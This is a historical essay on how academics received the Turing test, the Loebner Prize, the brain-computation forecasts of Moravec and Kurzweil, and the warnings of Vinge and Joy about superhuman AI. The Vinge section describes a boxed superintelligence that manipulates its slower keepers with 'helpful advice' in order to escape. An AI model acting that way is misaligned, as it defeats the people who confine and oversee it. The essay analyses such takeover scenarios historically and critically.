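Loebner answered that his contest was the first formal trial of the Turing test and that poor early winners would encourage other people to enter. He thought a dependable annual prize would give contestants time to pursue long-term goals. He even defended attempts to fly on springs, arguing that an early effort might have led to more comfortable coaches. Mozart had complained in 1781 that riding in a mail coach hurt his backside. Research does have such accidental benefits, but an award of $1,500 or $2,000 could not fund a laboratory through years without a win. When readers of an online magazine called the Turing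 test a poor measure of intelligence, Loebner (2003) replied in *Letters* that it was one measure and that he did not object to others.

### Planes that look like birds

In 1995 the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test itself in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. They pointed out that a machine passes when a judge fails to find a difference, which may mean only that the judge asked poor questions. They also objected that the test could not measure partial success. A program that gave itself away in one remark out of ten would almost always fail, so its designers could not tell whether they were getting closer. They thought the test called for "an artificial con artist", since the machine would have to hide any inhuman talent, such as fast arithmetic.

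Their best-known argument compares AI with aviation. For centuries inventors copied birds, adding feathers and sometimes a beak. The Wright brothers succeeded by solving the problems of lift, power, stability and control separately, by whatever means worked. No aeroplane could pass for a bird, and nobody considers that a failure of aeronautics. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook has a more famous version, in which aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

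The comparison is a good argument against imitation but a weaker one against aiming for general intelligence. The Wrights gave up imitating birds, but they still wanted to fly, and anyone could see whether their machine left the ground. Hayes and Ford suggested no equally clear demonstration of general intelligence. They also questioned whether AI needed that goal, writing that reproducing human intelligence was "unnecessary for the science and insufficient for the technology". They preferred machines that extend human thinking, and looked forward to "useful idiot savants" that would mow lawns and prepare tax returns.

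They answered worries about superintelligent machines in a footnote, writing that these seemed to assume the machine would have political ambitions and give in to human temptations. They also remarked that anyone who announced the Turing test as an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously. The remark is contemporary evidence of a loss of standing, but the reason they gave was the test's extreme difficulty, so it may reflect ordinary disbelief rather than stigma.

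### Dennett's Ferrari and Minsky's hundred dollars

Dennett tried to save the contest. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, eds., 2008), he says he chaired the prize committee for the second, third and fourth contests. He proposed preliminary rounds modelled on the compulsory figures in ice skating. Programs would first have to work out what pronouns referred to, or supply the unstated premise of an argument, and only those that succeeded would go on to chat with the judges.

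Loebner rejected the plan, and Dennett and his committee resigned. In Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), Dennett explained why a laboratory with a serious language program would stay away from the contest. He compared entering it to entering a Ferrari in a race to the foot of a mountain where the first car to drive over the cliff wins.

Minsky was ruder. In 1995 he noticed a clause in the rules that let Loebner revoke the prize if someone used its name without permission. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003), he wrote to two online discussion groups offering $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and end its "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner replied that he would stop only when a program won the gold medal. Since Minsky would then owe the winner $100, Loebner advertised him as a co-sponsor for years.

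John Sundman, who wrote the Salon articles, believed that academics despised Loebner because he exposed how little AI had achieved after decades of promises. Shieber's complaint that the contest had misled fellow scientists into thinking the field had stood still partly supports this. But Sundman admitted that he enjoyed annoying the AI establishment, and his explanation does not fit Dennett, who was a philosopher and had no failed AI program to hide.

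Douglas Lenat despised the first Loebner contest because it was not demanding enough. He told Discover magazine that restricting the questions made intelligence harder to detect (Zimmer 1992). In the same article, he described Cyc, his common-sense project, as an attempt to pass the Turing test and said his team would expect to win if it entered.

### What the contempt did

Few serious laboratories had entered the contest even before critics attacked it, so the critics probably did not drive them away. The Computer Museum boasted of more than 130 requests for application forms for the first contest, but Epstein told Zimmer that there were "not many more" entries than the six accepted. Shieber's article appeared more than two years later. AI's own institutions also gave the contest some attention. AI Magazine (1992) printed Epstein's report and a transcript from the winning program, and the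 AAAI conference published *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (1994) by Mauldin, a contestant.

The objections to the prize's design were sound, and none implied that general ability could not be measured. Dennett wanted harder language tests, and Nils Nilsson later proposed his employment test as a replacement for Turing's. In 2012 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test close to Dennett's idea, using sentences such as "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too big". A program has to determine whether "it" means the jug or the cupboard, which takes some knowledge of jugs and cupboards.

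Shieber went further, arguing that any behavioural test easy enough for the programs of the day would be too narrow to be scientifically interesting. He applied this even to DARPA's Message Understanding Conferences, where he saw competitors turning to simple tricks such as spotting key words. He wanted to replace contests with a committee of experts that would reward promising discoveries. If he was right, nobody could have measured progress towards general intelligence until someone had nearly built it. DARPA kept funding narrow tests anyway, but tests of general ability had no such sponsor, so they were more vulnerable to this kind of argument.

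Cautious academics interested in measuring general machine intelligence, or in its dangers, had reason to keep their distance from the Loebner Prize and the claims made around it. The contest was the most visible test of such intelligence, but hobbyists won it with evasive chatter, and its organiser, Epstein, made the kind of claims that the norm of modesty discouraged. Shieber quotes Epstein's 1992 article, which called thinking computers "a new race" and asked whether they should vote. In his introduction to the 2008 anthology, Epstein expected a machine intelligence to emerge within a few decades and spread through the internet, and wondered whether it would step on people like ants. It is unclear how many academics kept their distance because of the prize, since its critics left no record of rejecting anyone's research on those grounds.

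Hutchens (1996), a Loebner Prize contestant, wrote in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that researchers had lost much of their enthusiasm since ELIZA and had become "humble about our research goals". He credited the contest with getting "bedroom programmers" interested in machine intelligence again, although he called his two entries "glorious hacks" and thought the contest was doomed.

### The end of the prize and the return of the test

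In 1995 the organisers let judges ask about anything, and according to Hutchens the programs did considerably worse. Loebner had hoped the contest would measure the state of the art, but the rules changed too often for that. Shah (2009) reports that the highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006, and attributes the fall to the new format. Loebner held two of the contests in his New York apartment. Nobody ever won the $100,000 prize. Loebner died in 2016, and the last contest, in 2019, had no panel of judges, according to Wikipedia's *Loebner Prize*.

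In 2014 the organisers of a separate event claimed that a program called Eugene Goostman, twice a runner-up for the Loebner Prize, had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to overlook its bad grammar and ignorance, much as PC Therapist's whimsy had done.

Language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text, have since produced much stronger results under better controls. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two preregistered, randomised experiments with separate groups of participants. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. A program that participants could not tell from a human would be judged the human about 50% of the time.

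| Program | How often participants chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Participants picked out the real person only 27% of the time when the alternative was GPT-4.5, far below the 70% Turing forecast for 2000. The result for LLaMa did not differ significantly from chance. Jones and Bergen call these results the first empirical evidence that any artificial system passes a standard three-party Turing test. Some researchers now want a more demanding version, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) proposes one as a foundation for evaluating AGI.

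The two lowest scores support much of what Hayes and Ford said in 1995. Participants took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, even though GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA mostly rearranges what its users type. A program's score probably depends heavily on how well it imitates an ordinary person. Cynthia Clay lost votes in 1991 for knowing too much about Shakespeare, and a language model that answers every question fully and correctly has the same problem.

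## How academics received the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, made the best-known forecasts of human-level AI in these years. Each estimated how much computing the human brain does, then projected the falling price of computers to predict when an ordinary buyer could afford that much. Academics reviewed, debated and mocked the forecasts, but few of their objections concerned the arithmetic.

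### From the retina to the whole brain

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec traces his figures to the early 1970s, when he worked on computer vision and found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to process stereo images in real time. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 switching operations a second, a million times as many as AI researchers' computers could perform. Colleagues found this horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would require two Newtons and three Einsteins.

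In 1974 Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could connect enough cheap processors in about ten years. By the end of the decade he estimated 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories did. Nobody started either project, so these forecasts were never tested.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec again began his calculation with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. A later version appears in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998), an extract from his second book, *Robot*.

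1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

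The third step is the weakest, and Moravec called it a risky extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of the brain that handle language or planning do about as much computing, for their size, as the part that finds edges. The result also depends on whether one scales up by neuron count or by volume. In *Mind Children* he had used neuron count and got 10^13. The counts in the later extract, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would give only 10^12. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

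Moravec's total comes to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that would reproduce the combined function of a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each neuron.

### Kurzweil's larger number

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil counted connections. He took 10^11 neurons, gave each 10^3 connections, and assumed that every connection performs 200 operations a second:

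10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 operations a second

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. Moravec explained the difference in a talk at Stanford in April 2000, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* He said Kurzweil would get a larger number if he wanted to imitate the brain at the level of neurons, whereas Moravec himself preferred to replace a few hundred neurons at a time with the most efficient code that could do their job.

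A factor of 200 has a modest effect on the forecast date. Eight doublings multiply capacity by 256, so fewer than eight close the gap. The larger estimate therefore delays the forecast by about 8 years if capacity doubles every 12 months, and by about 11 years if it doubles every 18 months.

| Book | Operations a second needed | When a buyer could afford them |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
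| Moravec, *Robot* (1999) | 10^14 | $1,000 computer by about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer by about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 10^16 | $1,000 computer by about 2020 |

Moravec's dates vary a little. In the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have hardware to match the brain in the 2020s, but in his 2004 history he put this at about 2030.

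Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was far higher than Moravec's, yet he expected affordable hardware to match it sooner because he assumed faster growth. In January 1999 he told an audience at a San Francisco bookshop that computing power was now doubling every year, according to a listener's post to a mailing list. Over 20 years, doubling every year multiplies capacity by about a million, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 10,000. The listener was uneasy about this and calculated that Kurzweil's remarks about 2050 implied about 50 more doublings, a 10^15-fold increase, when by Kurzweil's own count there had been 32 in the past century.

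### Hardware without software

All four dates in the table are for hardware. The most natural objection for AI researchers was that these become dates for human-level AI only if someone also knows what to program. McCarthy had made this objection in the 1970s, and John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented genetic algorithms, made it again at Stanford in 2000. Holland said that people understood intelligence only slightly, and compared the problem to fusion power, where billions of dollars over five decades had not made up for the lack of a good theory.

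In his 1998 paper, Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Until around 1990, researchers in his field had been limited to about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) of computing power. When robots got 100 MIPS, they began to do things that had been impossible, such as driving long distances at speed. This is evidence that slow computers had been one obstacle, but it can't show that no others remained.

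Kurzweil pointed to falling software prices. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, he recalled that a speech-recognition package in 1985 cost $5,000, had a 1,000-word vocabulary, could not handle continuous speech and required three hours of training. When he wrote the essay, a package cost $50. But the price of a copy also falls when more people buy the program, and speech recognition is a narrow task.

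The computer scientist Peter Kassan pressed the objection hardest. In his Skeptic magazine article *A.I. Gone Awry*, he conceded that hardware was improving quickly but denied that software was. He wrote that a personal computer should have been about 100,000 times more powerful than one from 25 years earlier, but that word processors had plainly not improved that much.

Kassan also thought that Moravec and Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain. He estimated that the cerebral cortex has 10^15 connections, each needing at least 10,000 numbers to describe it, and thought a computer might have to process all of those numbers 1,000 times a second. These figures imply 10^22 operations a second, 500,000 times Kurzweil's estimate, but 19 doublings of computing power would cover the difference. If hardware had been the only problem and had kept improving as before, Kassan's figures would have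 delayed Kurzweil's date by 19 to 28 years.

Kassan's better argument concerned the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists had studied it for about 40 years and mapped its nervous system, but according to Kassan, nobody had produced a working computer model of it. A shortage of computing power could not explain this. The example is strong evidence against Kurzweil's plan to learn the brain's methods by examining it in microscopic detail, but weaker evidence against Moravec, who never meant to copy neurons.

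Kassan then calculated that if every connection in the cortex took one line of code, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and contain about 20 trillion errors. But he had just allowed that the program might be fairly simple and the complexity might lie in the data, which undercut his calculation. Neural networks already worked this way, with a short training program and many learned weights.

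Drew McDermott, who had opened the 1984 panel on a possible AI winter, published the most orthodox reply, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), a seven-page paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The following year the journal published Ben Goertzel's 13-page response to both men, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Goertzel thought Kurzweil had described one plausible route to the first human-level AI, emulation of the brain. He rejected McDermott's argument against the idea that such machines would then improve themselves far beyond the human level. AI's leading journal had printed an attack on Kurzweil's forecast and a partial defence of it within about a year. This is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on the subject, but both papers came out after the worst of the silence that Shane Legg and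 others remembered.

### Searle's review

The most prominent academic review was by the philosopher John Searle of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote about Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power and what computers would do, but argued that none of it was relevant to consciousness.

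Searle adapted his Chinese Room argument of 1980 to chess because Kurzweil had emphasized Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. In his version, a man who does not know chess is locked in a room. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks them up in a rule book and passes back other symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins games, but he understands nothing about chess. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules does not understand chess either, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

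Searle also distinguished simulating a process from duplicating it. Nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. Similarly, he thought a simulated brain need not be conscious, because real brains produce consciousness through specific biological processes. He accepted that an artificial device made of other materials might also produce consciousness, but thought that manipulating symbols was not enough to do so.

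Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the next month. He wrote that the man in the room is only the central processor, and that the understanding is spread across the whole system of rules and notes, just as no single neuron in Kurzweil's head understands English. He added that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest pizza, and that he was proposing a working replacement for the brain in that sense. Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous, because a pocket calculator produces the same answers as a person without the conscious thoughts that go with doing a sum.

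Philosophers still argue about whether Searle was right. The answer hardly affects the forecasts, because even if he was, a computer could reach human-level AI by 2029 or any other year without being conscious. His argument does count against another claim in Kurzweil's book, that people would one day live on as software, since a copy without consciousness would be no use to the person copied.

Kurzweil also complained that Searle had ignored his main thesis. He had never claimed that fast hardware was enough, and said that engineers would learn how to organise it by studying the brain. Searle replied that the book contained virtually nothing about how the brain works. This was the most useful disagreement of the exchange because it concerned how anyone would develop the software, though they gave it only a few sentences.

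### Doubts about the curves

Other critics distrusted extending a trend for decades. At a 2007 conference on the subject, Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, pointed out that many things do not accelerate. Reason (2007) reports him saying that global economic output had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly projecting information technology, and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory had cost $2,275 in 1977, about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a vastly better iMac cost $1,149 in 2007.

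Both points are sound. Norvig's examples count little against a forecast about the price of computing, which had fallen steeply for decades. They count more against *The Singularity Is Near*, in which Kurzweil extended the same pattern to medicine and the whole economy and predicted that human life would be transformed around 2045.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, responded to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with a blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*. He granted that people might have superintelligent machines and uploaded brains in a hundred years, but he thought this less likely than his fellow enthusiasts did, and no excuse for neglecting poverty or climate change. Although his title made fun of Kurzweil's, Aaronson treated the book's predictions like any other forecast and disputed their probability and timing.

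*Attack of the Glib Reductionists*, an essay on a University of Louvain website, called the prediction "breathless" and compared it to jumping six inches into the air and deducing what space travel might be like. The comparison assumes what it needs to show. A jump tells you nothing about space travel because jumps do not get twice as high every 18 months, as computing power was said to do.

### Hofstadter's symposium

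Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tried hardest to get academics to discuss the forecasts. On 1 April 2000 he held a public symposium at Stanford titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart forwarded the announcement to a mailing list (*Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, 2000). The organisers evidently expected readers to suspect a joke, since they wrote that the books by Kurzweil and Moravec were "not the works of crackpots" and that the national press had often reviewed them favourably. They also called the scenarios surrealistic and often shocking.

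Stanford's computer science and philosophy departments were among the sponsors. Besides Kurzweil, Moravec and Holland, the speakers were Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, whose essay on the dangers of such technologies had just appeared in Wired; the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle; Kevin Kelly of Wired; the radio astronomer Frank Drake; and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming. In The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a member of the audience estimated the crowd at 700 to 800.

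The speakers disagreed mostly about timing and danger, according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*. Moravec expected robots to progress over thirty or forty years from the abilities of a lizard to learning like a mouse, then to rehearsing their actions in imagination, and finally to reasoning. Koza thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take much more computing power. Kelly answered the question in the symposium's title with a flat no, because he expected machines to fill many specialised niches but none to replace people altogether. He later insisted in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that "The question was serious."

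In *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, called the event the best debate on machine intelligence in academia for years. The institute was an interested party, since Merkle was one of its own people. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel, and he had invited nobody who thought, as Searle did, that manipulating symbols could never amount to a mind. Mainstream AI was also thinly represented. Apart from Moravec, no speaker was known for work on vision, language or planning, the main subjects of AI conferences. It is unclear whether such researchers declined or Hofstadter never invited them. Hofstadter afterwards told the audience member who reported on the debate that he had heard nothing new.

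Hofstadter seems to have complained about his colleagues at a later meeting. A blog post called *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* describes him at a Singularity Summit at Stanford, sceptical of Kurzweil's short timescales and promises of immortality, but concerned that mainstream science was neither taking the core ideas seriously nor producing serious arguments against them. The blogger was unsure whether this was in 2007 or 2009, but it was probably 2006, the year MIRI's *Singularity Summit* gives for the Stanford meeting. This evidence is second-hand, but the complaint carries more weight than most because it came from a sceptic with no forecast of his own to defend.

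### Answering the author

Hofstadter told an interviewer that Kurzweil and Moravec were intelligent men whose books mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that he could hardly separate them. In a 2008 interview quoted on Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that Kurzweil was terrified by his own mortality. That fear may be a reason to check whether Kurzweil's predicted dates fall within his own lifetime, but it doesn't show that his neuron counts are wrong.

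In the same interview, excerpted in *Hofstadter on AI*, Hofstadter also said he was very glad that AI still had a very long way to go, and that he preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". People who dislike a prospect this much may underestimate how likely it is, as those who long for it may overestimate it.

Kassan gave real arguments against brain simulation but dealt with Moravec's robots much more quickly. He called the predictions the stuff of science fiction and cited the subtitle of Moravec's book, *Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, as proof. He reported Moravec's date for the hardware without mentioning the retina calculation behind it or explaining what was wrong with it.

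The forecasters had made this kind of response easier. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained predictions about virtual sex and immortality along with the figures for computing power, and Searle quoted the predictions about sex at some length. A professor who thought these passages absurd could stop reading before reaching the arithmetic. Kurzweil also offered his record as evidence, reminding readers that he had predicted a computer's victory at chess to within a year, so he could not fairly object when critics discussed his reputation.

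Their places of publication did not help their reception either. Moravec published his 1998 paper in the Journal of Transhumanism, which few AI researchers would have read. According to a mailing-list post of July 2001, Kurzweil's full answer to Searle was to appear in a book from the Discovery Institute, an organisation best known for opposing the theory of evolution.

Some academics joined the argument openly. Rodney Brooks introduced a public debate on machine consciousness between Kurzweil and the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, and praised Kurzweil's inventions and prizes (*Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*). In *What about the Singularity?*, on a University of Michigan faculty page, BJK (2006) wrote that people might look back in 2050 and laugh at the idea, "But perhaps not." Kurzweil spoke at the Dartmouth anniversary conference in July 2006.

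This reception is not strong evidence of stigma in the strict sense. Kurzweil ran his own companies and did not need a university's approval, and Moravec kept his position at Carnegie Mellon. Both also gave dates for their forecasts, so academics who scoffed may only have thought the dates were wrong. Still, junior researchers who saw the scoffing could have learned not to talk about human-level AI as a goal.

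### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. By 2025, graphics cards costing less than $1,000 could perform tens of trillions of ordinary arithmetic operations a second, and more than 100 trillion at the low precision that neural networks use. The comparison with his 10^14 instructions a second is loose, since an instruction and an arithmetic operation are different units, but his deadline was about 2030. Kurzweil's forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by 2020 was wrong, since even the 2025 cards fall well short of that.

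Moravec was too optimistic about robots. He told the Stanford audience that a vacuum cleaner able to map a house would be on sale before 2010, and that a universal robot, able to do a different chore with each new program its owner loaded, would follow by perhaps 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners did go on sale, but a household in 2010 could not buy anything like the universal robot.

Kurzweil did better on the Turing test, which he expected a machine to pass by 2029. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in the experiments published in 2025, though a longer test with expert judges would be harder. The developers of language models did not reverse-engineer the brain, which was the route Kurzweil had described to Searle. But training the models took far more computing power than any earlier AI program had used, so both forecasters were right that hardware mattered much more than critics such as Kassan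 believed.

Hofstadter gave up much of his earlier scepticism in an interview posted in June 2023, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts. According to *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said the accelerating progress in AI had "caught me off guard" and compared his terror to watching a tsunami approach.

At least one reader acted on the forecasts. Shane Legg told TIME in 2023 that he made his forecast of human-level AI by 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that it later led him to return to university. He was speaking from memory, but the forecast was in print by 2011, when he gave an interviewer a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He still held this view in 2023.

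Legg's date, 2028, is two years away, and people dispute whether any existing system already qualifies as human-level AI. If 2028 ends without it, his forecast will not have been refuted, because he gave it only an even chance. Only his last figure, for 2050, is confident enough that a single outcome could count heavily against it.

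## How AI researchers answered Vinge and Joy, 1993 to 2000

Moravec and Kurzweil wrote mainly about when machines would match people, while Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy asked whether people would survive it. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave his warning at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published his in *Wired* in April 2000. Neither man worked in AI, nor did most of the people who answered them in detail.

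### Vinge's argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He listed four ways this intelligence could arise. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge relied on Moravec's *Mind Children* for the hardware trend.

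Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his deadline from moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge called the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans the Singularity, meaning a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. Like the statistician I. J. Good, who had conjectured an intelligence explosion in 1965, he expected the first such machines to design better ones. But he thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

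Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge rejected both ideas. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. While a master spent one minute considering a suggestion, the prisoner would have nearly two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also let him escape.

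Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so people competing with each other would choose the unrestricted machine. He thought competition would also defeat laws against the research, which would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

Vinge's argument about rules is stronger than his story of the house. In the story, he assumed that the machine would try to leave, but gave no reason why it would. The argument about rules relies instead on rivalry between people, which is easy to believe in. It also relies on the assumption that making a machine safer always makes it less capable, and he offered no evidence for that.

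Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. A single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers believed, and the computers of 1993 could then be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Vinge had hoped that closer links between people and computers would be safer than AI, but in the end he was sure only that they might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had warned that such links could create a sinister elite.

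### The first replies

NASA printed Vinge's paper in the symposium's proceedings, and the magazine Whole Earth Review published a slightly revised version that winter. AI researchers had no professional reason to read either publication. According to the abstract of NASA's *Vision 21*, the symposium was meant to stimulate thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years. Contributors also discussed rocket engines, a base on Mars and the colonisation of the galaxy. Vinge allowed anyone to copy his paper, and one copy, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared under Moravec's web address at Carnegie Mellon.

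The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), include half a page of notes from an informal session with Vinge. The notes mention sculptors who use computers and public access to the internet, but not danger. Moravec, the only AI researcher among the four keynote speakers, also sat on a panel with Vinge, where the chairman asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people and factories could produce them.

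Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge remarked that Moravec had not said "competing against us", and Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game." He expected companies to automate every job, from the president to the sales force. The companies' taxes would support people, who would be "just retired". Later the companies would move into space and have little to do with humans.

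Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that machines would compete. He said they have no drive to reproduce, so they would probably cooperate and stagnate unless people programmed them to compete. Moravec replied that evolution would act on companies whatever drives their computers had, because the companies that expanded most would come to dominate. Vinge added that people with a motive for making robots competitive would probably build the first successful ones.

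Moravec, an AI researcher, publicly accepted both Vinge's premise and the outcome. His forecast is weakest on taxes, because someone would still have to be able to make the companies pay them once the companies no longer needed human customers or workers.

### Hanson's thirty-four invitations

Five years later Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier done AI research at Lockheed and NASA, tried to get Vinge's idea examined properly. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) lists the 34 people he invited to comment, including himself. He limited each person to 1,500 words, according to his *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), a notice to the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians, enthusiasts for radical technologies such as life extension, then held an open discussion on their list for two weeks in September.

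Thirteen people wrote comments, including the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the novelist David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen and Hanson himself. None appears to have held an academic post in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a superhuman machine, but he was a self-taught teenager. The open discussion drew in few others. A selection of 15 posts from it, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), contains messages from eight people, all but one of whom were either Vinge or on the original list of 34.

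Hanson invited only two prominent AI researchers to comment, Minsky and Moravec, and neither did. With so few invited, this doesn't show that AI researchers in general refused to discuss the subject. Fear of ridicule can't explain the two men's silence, since both had already published their expectation that robots would succeed us.

It is still unclear whether AI's own journals ignored Vinge. Finding out would require going through *AI Magazine*, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and the main conference proceedings for 1993 to 2000. In *Singularity*, a message to the same list in September 1998, Hanson asked why, if so many people believed in a very rapid runaway, he could find no coherent published analysis that had passed an editor. He was complaining about the idea's supporters. Journals mostly print replies to articles that researchers have read and can cite, and Vinge had published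 his in a volume about space and a general magazine.

The AI literature also contained some discussion of the subject. In a 1995 footnote on superintelligent machines, Hayes and Ford raised the same doubt about a machine's ambitions that Krueger had raised on the NASA panel. Vinge's argument about rules partly avoids this objection, because ambitious people who choose the most capable machine can cause the trouble even if the machine has no ambition.

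Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) published some version of Hanson's collection in the book *The Transhumanist Reader*, fifteen years after they had written it.

### Joy's case for giving up some research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he took the idea seriously this time because he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

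The book quoted a passage arguing that people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, although its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy also took a comparison from Moravec's *Robot*. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that robot industries in a completely free market would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this by taxing the robots.

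Joy added the argument that a bomb explodes only once, but something that copies itself can keep doing damage. If one device copied itself every day, and each copy did the same, there would be more than a billion after 30 days. Joy saw this danger in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but he thought small groups could use these newer technologies because they would require only knowledge.

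Joy considered defensive shields and rejected them, partly because a nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet might attack the living things it was meant to protect. He thought the only realistic course was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. He admitted that inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

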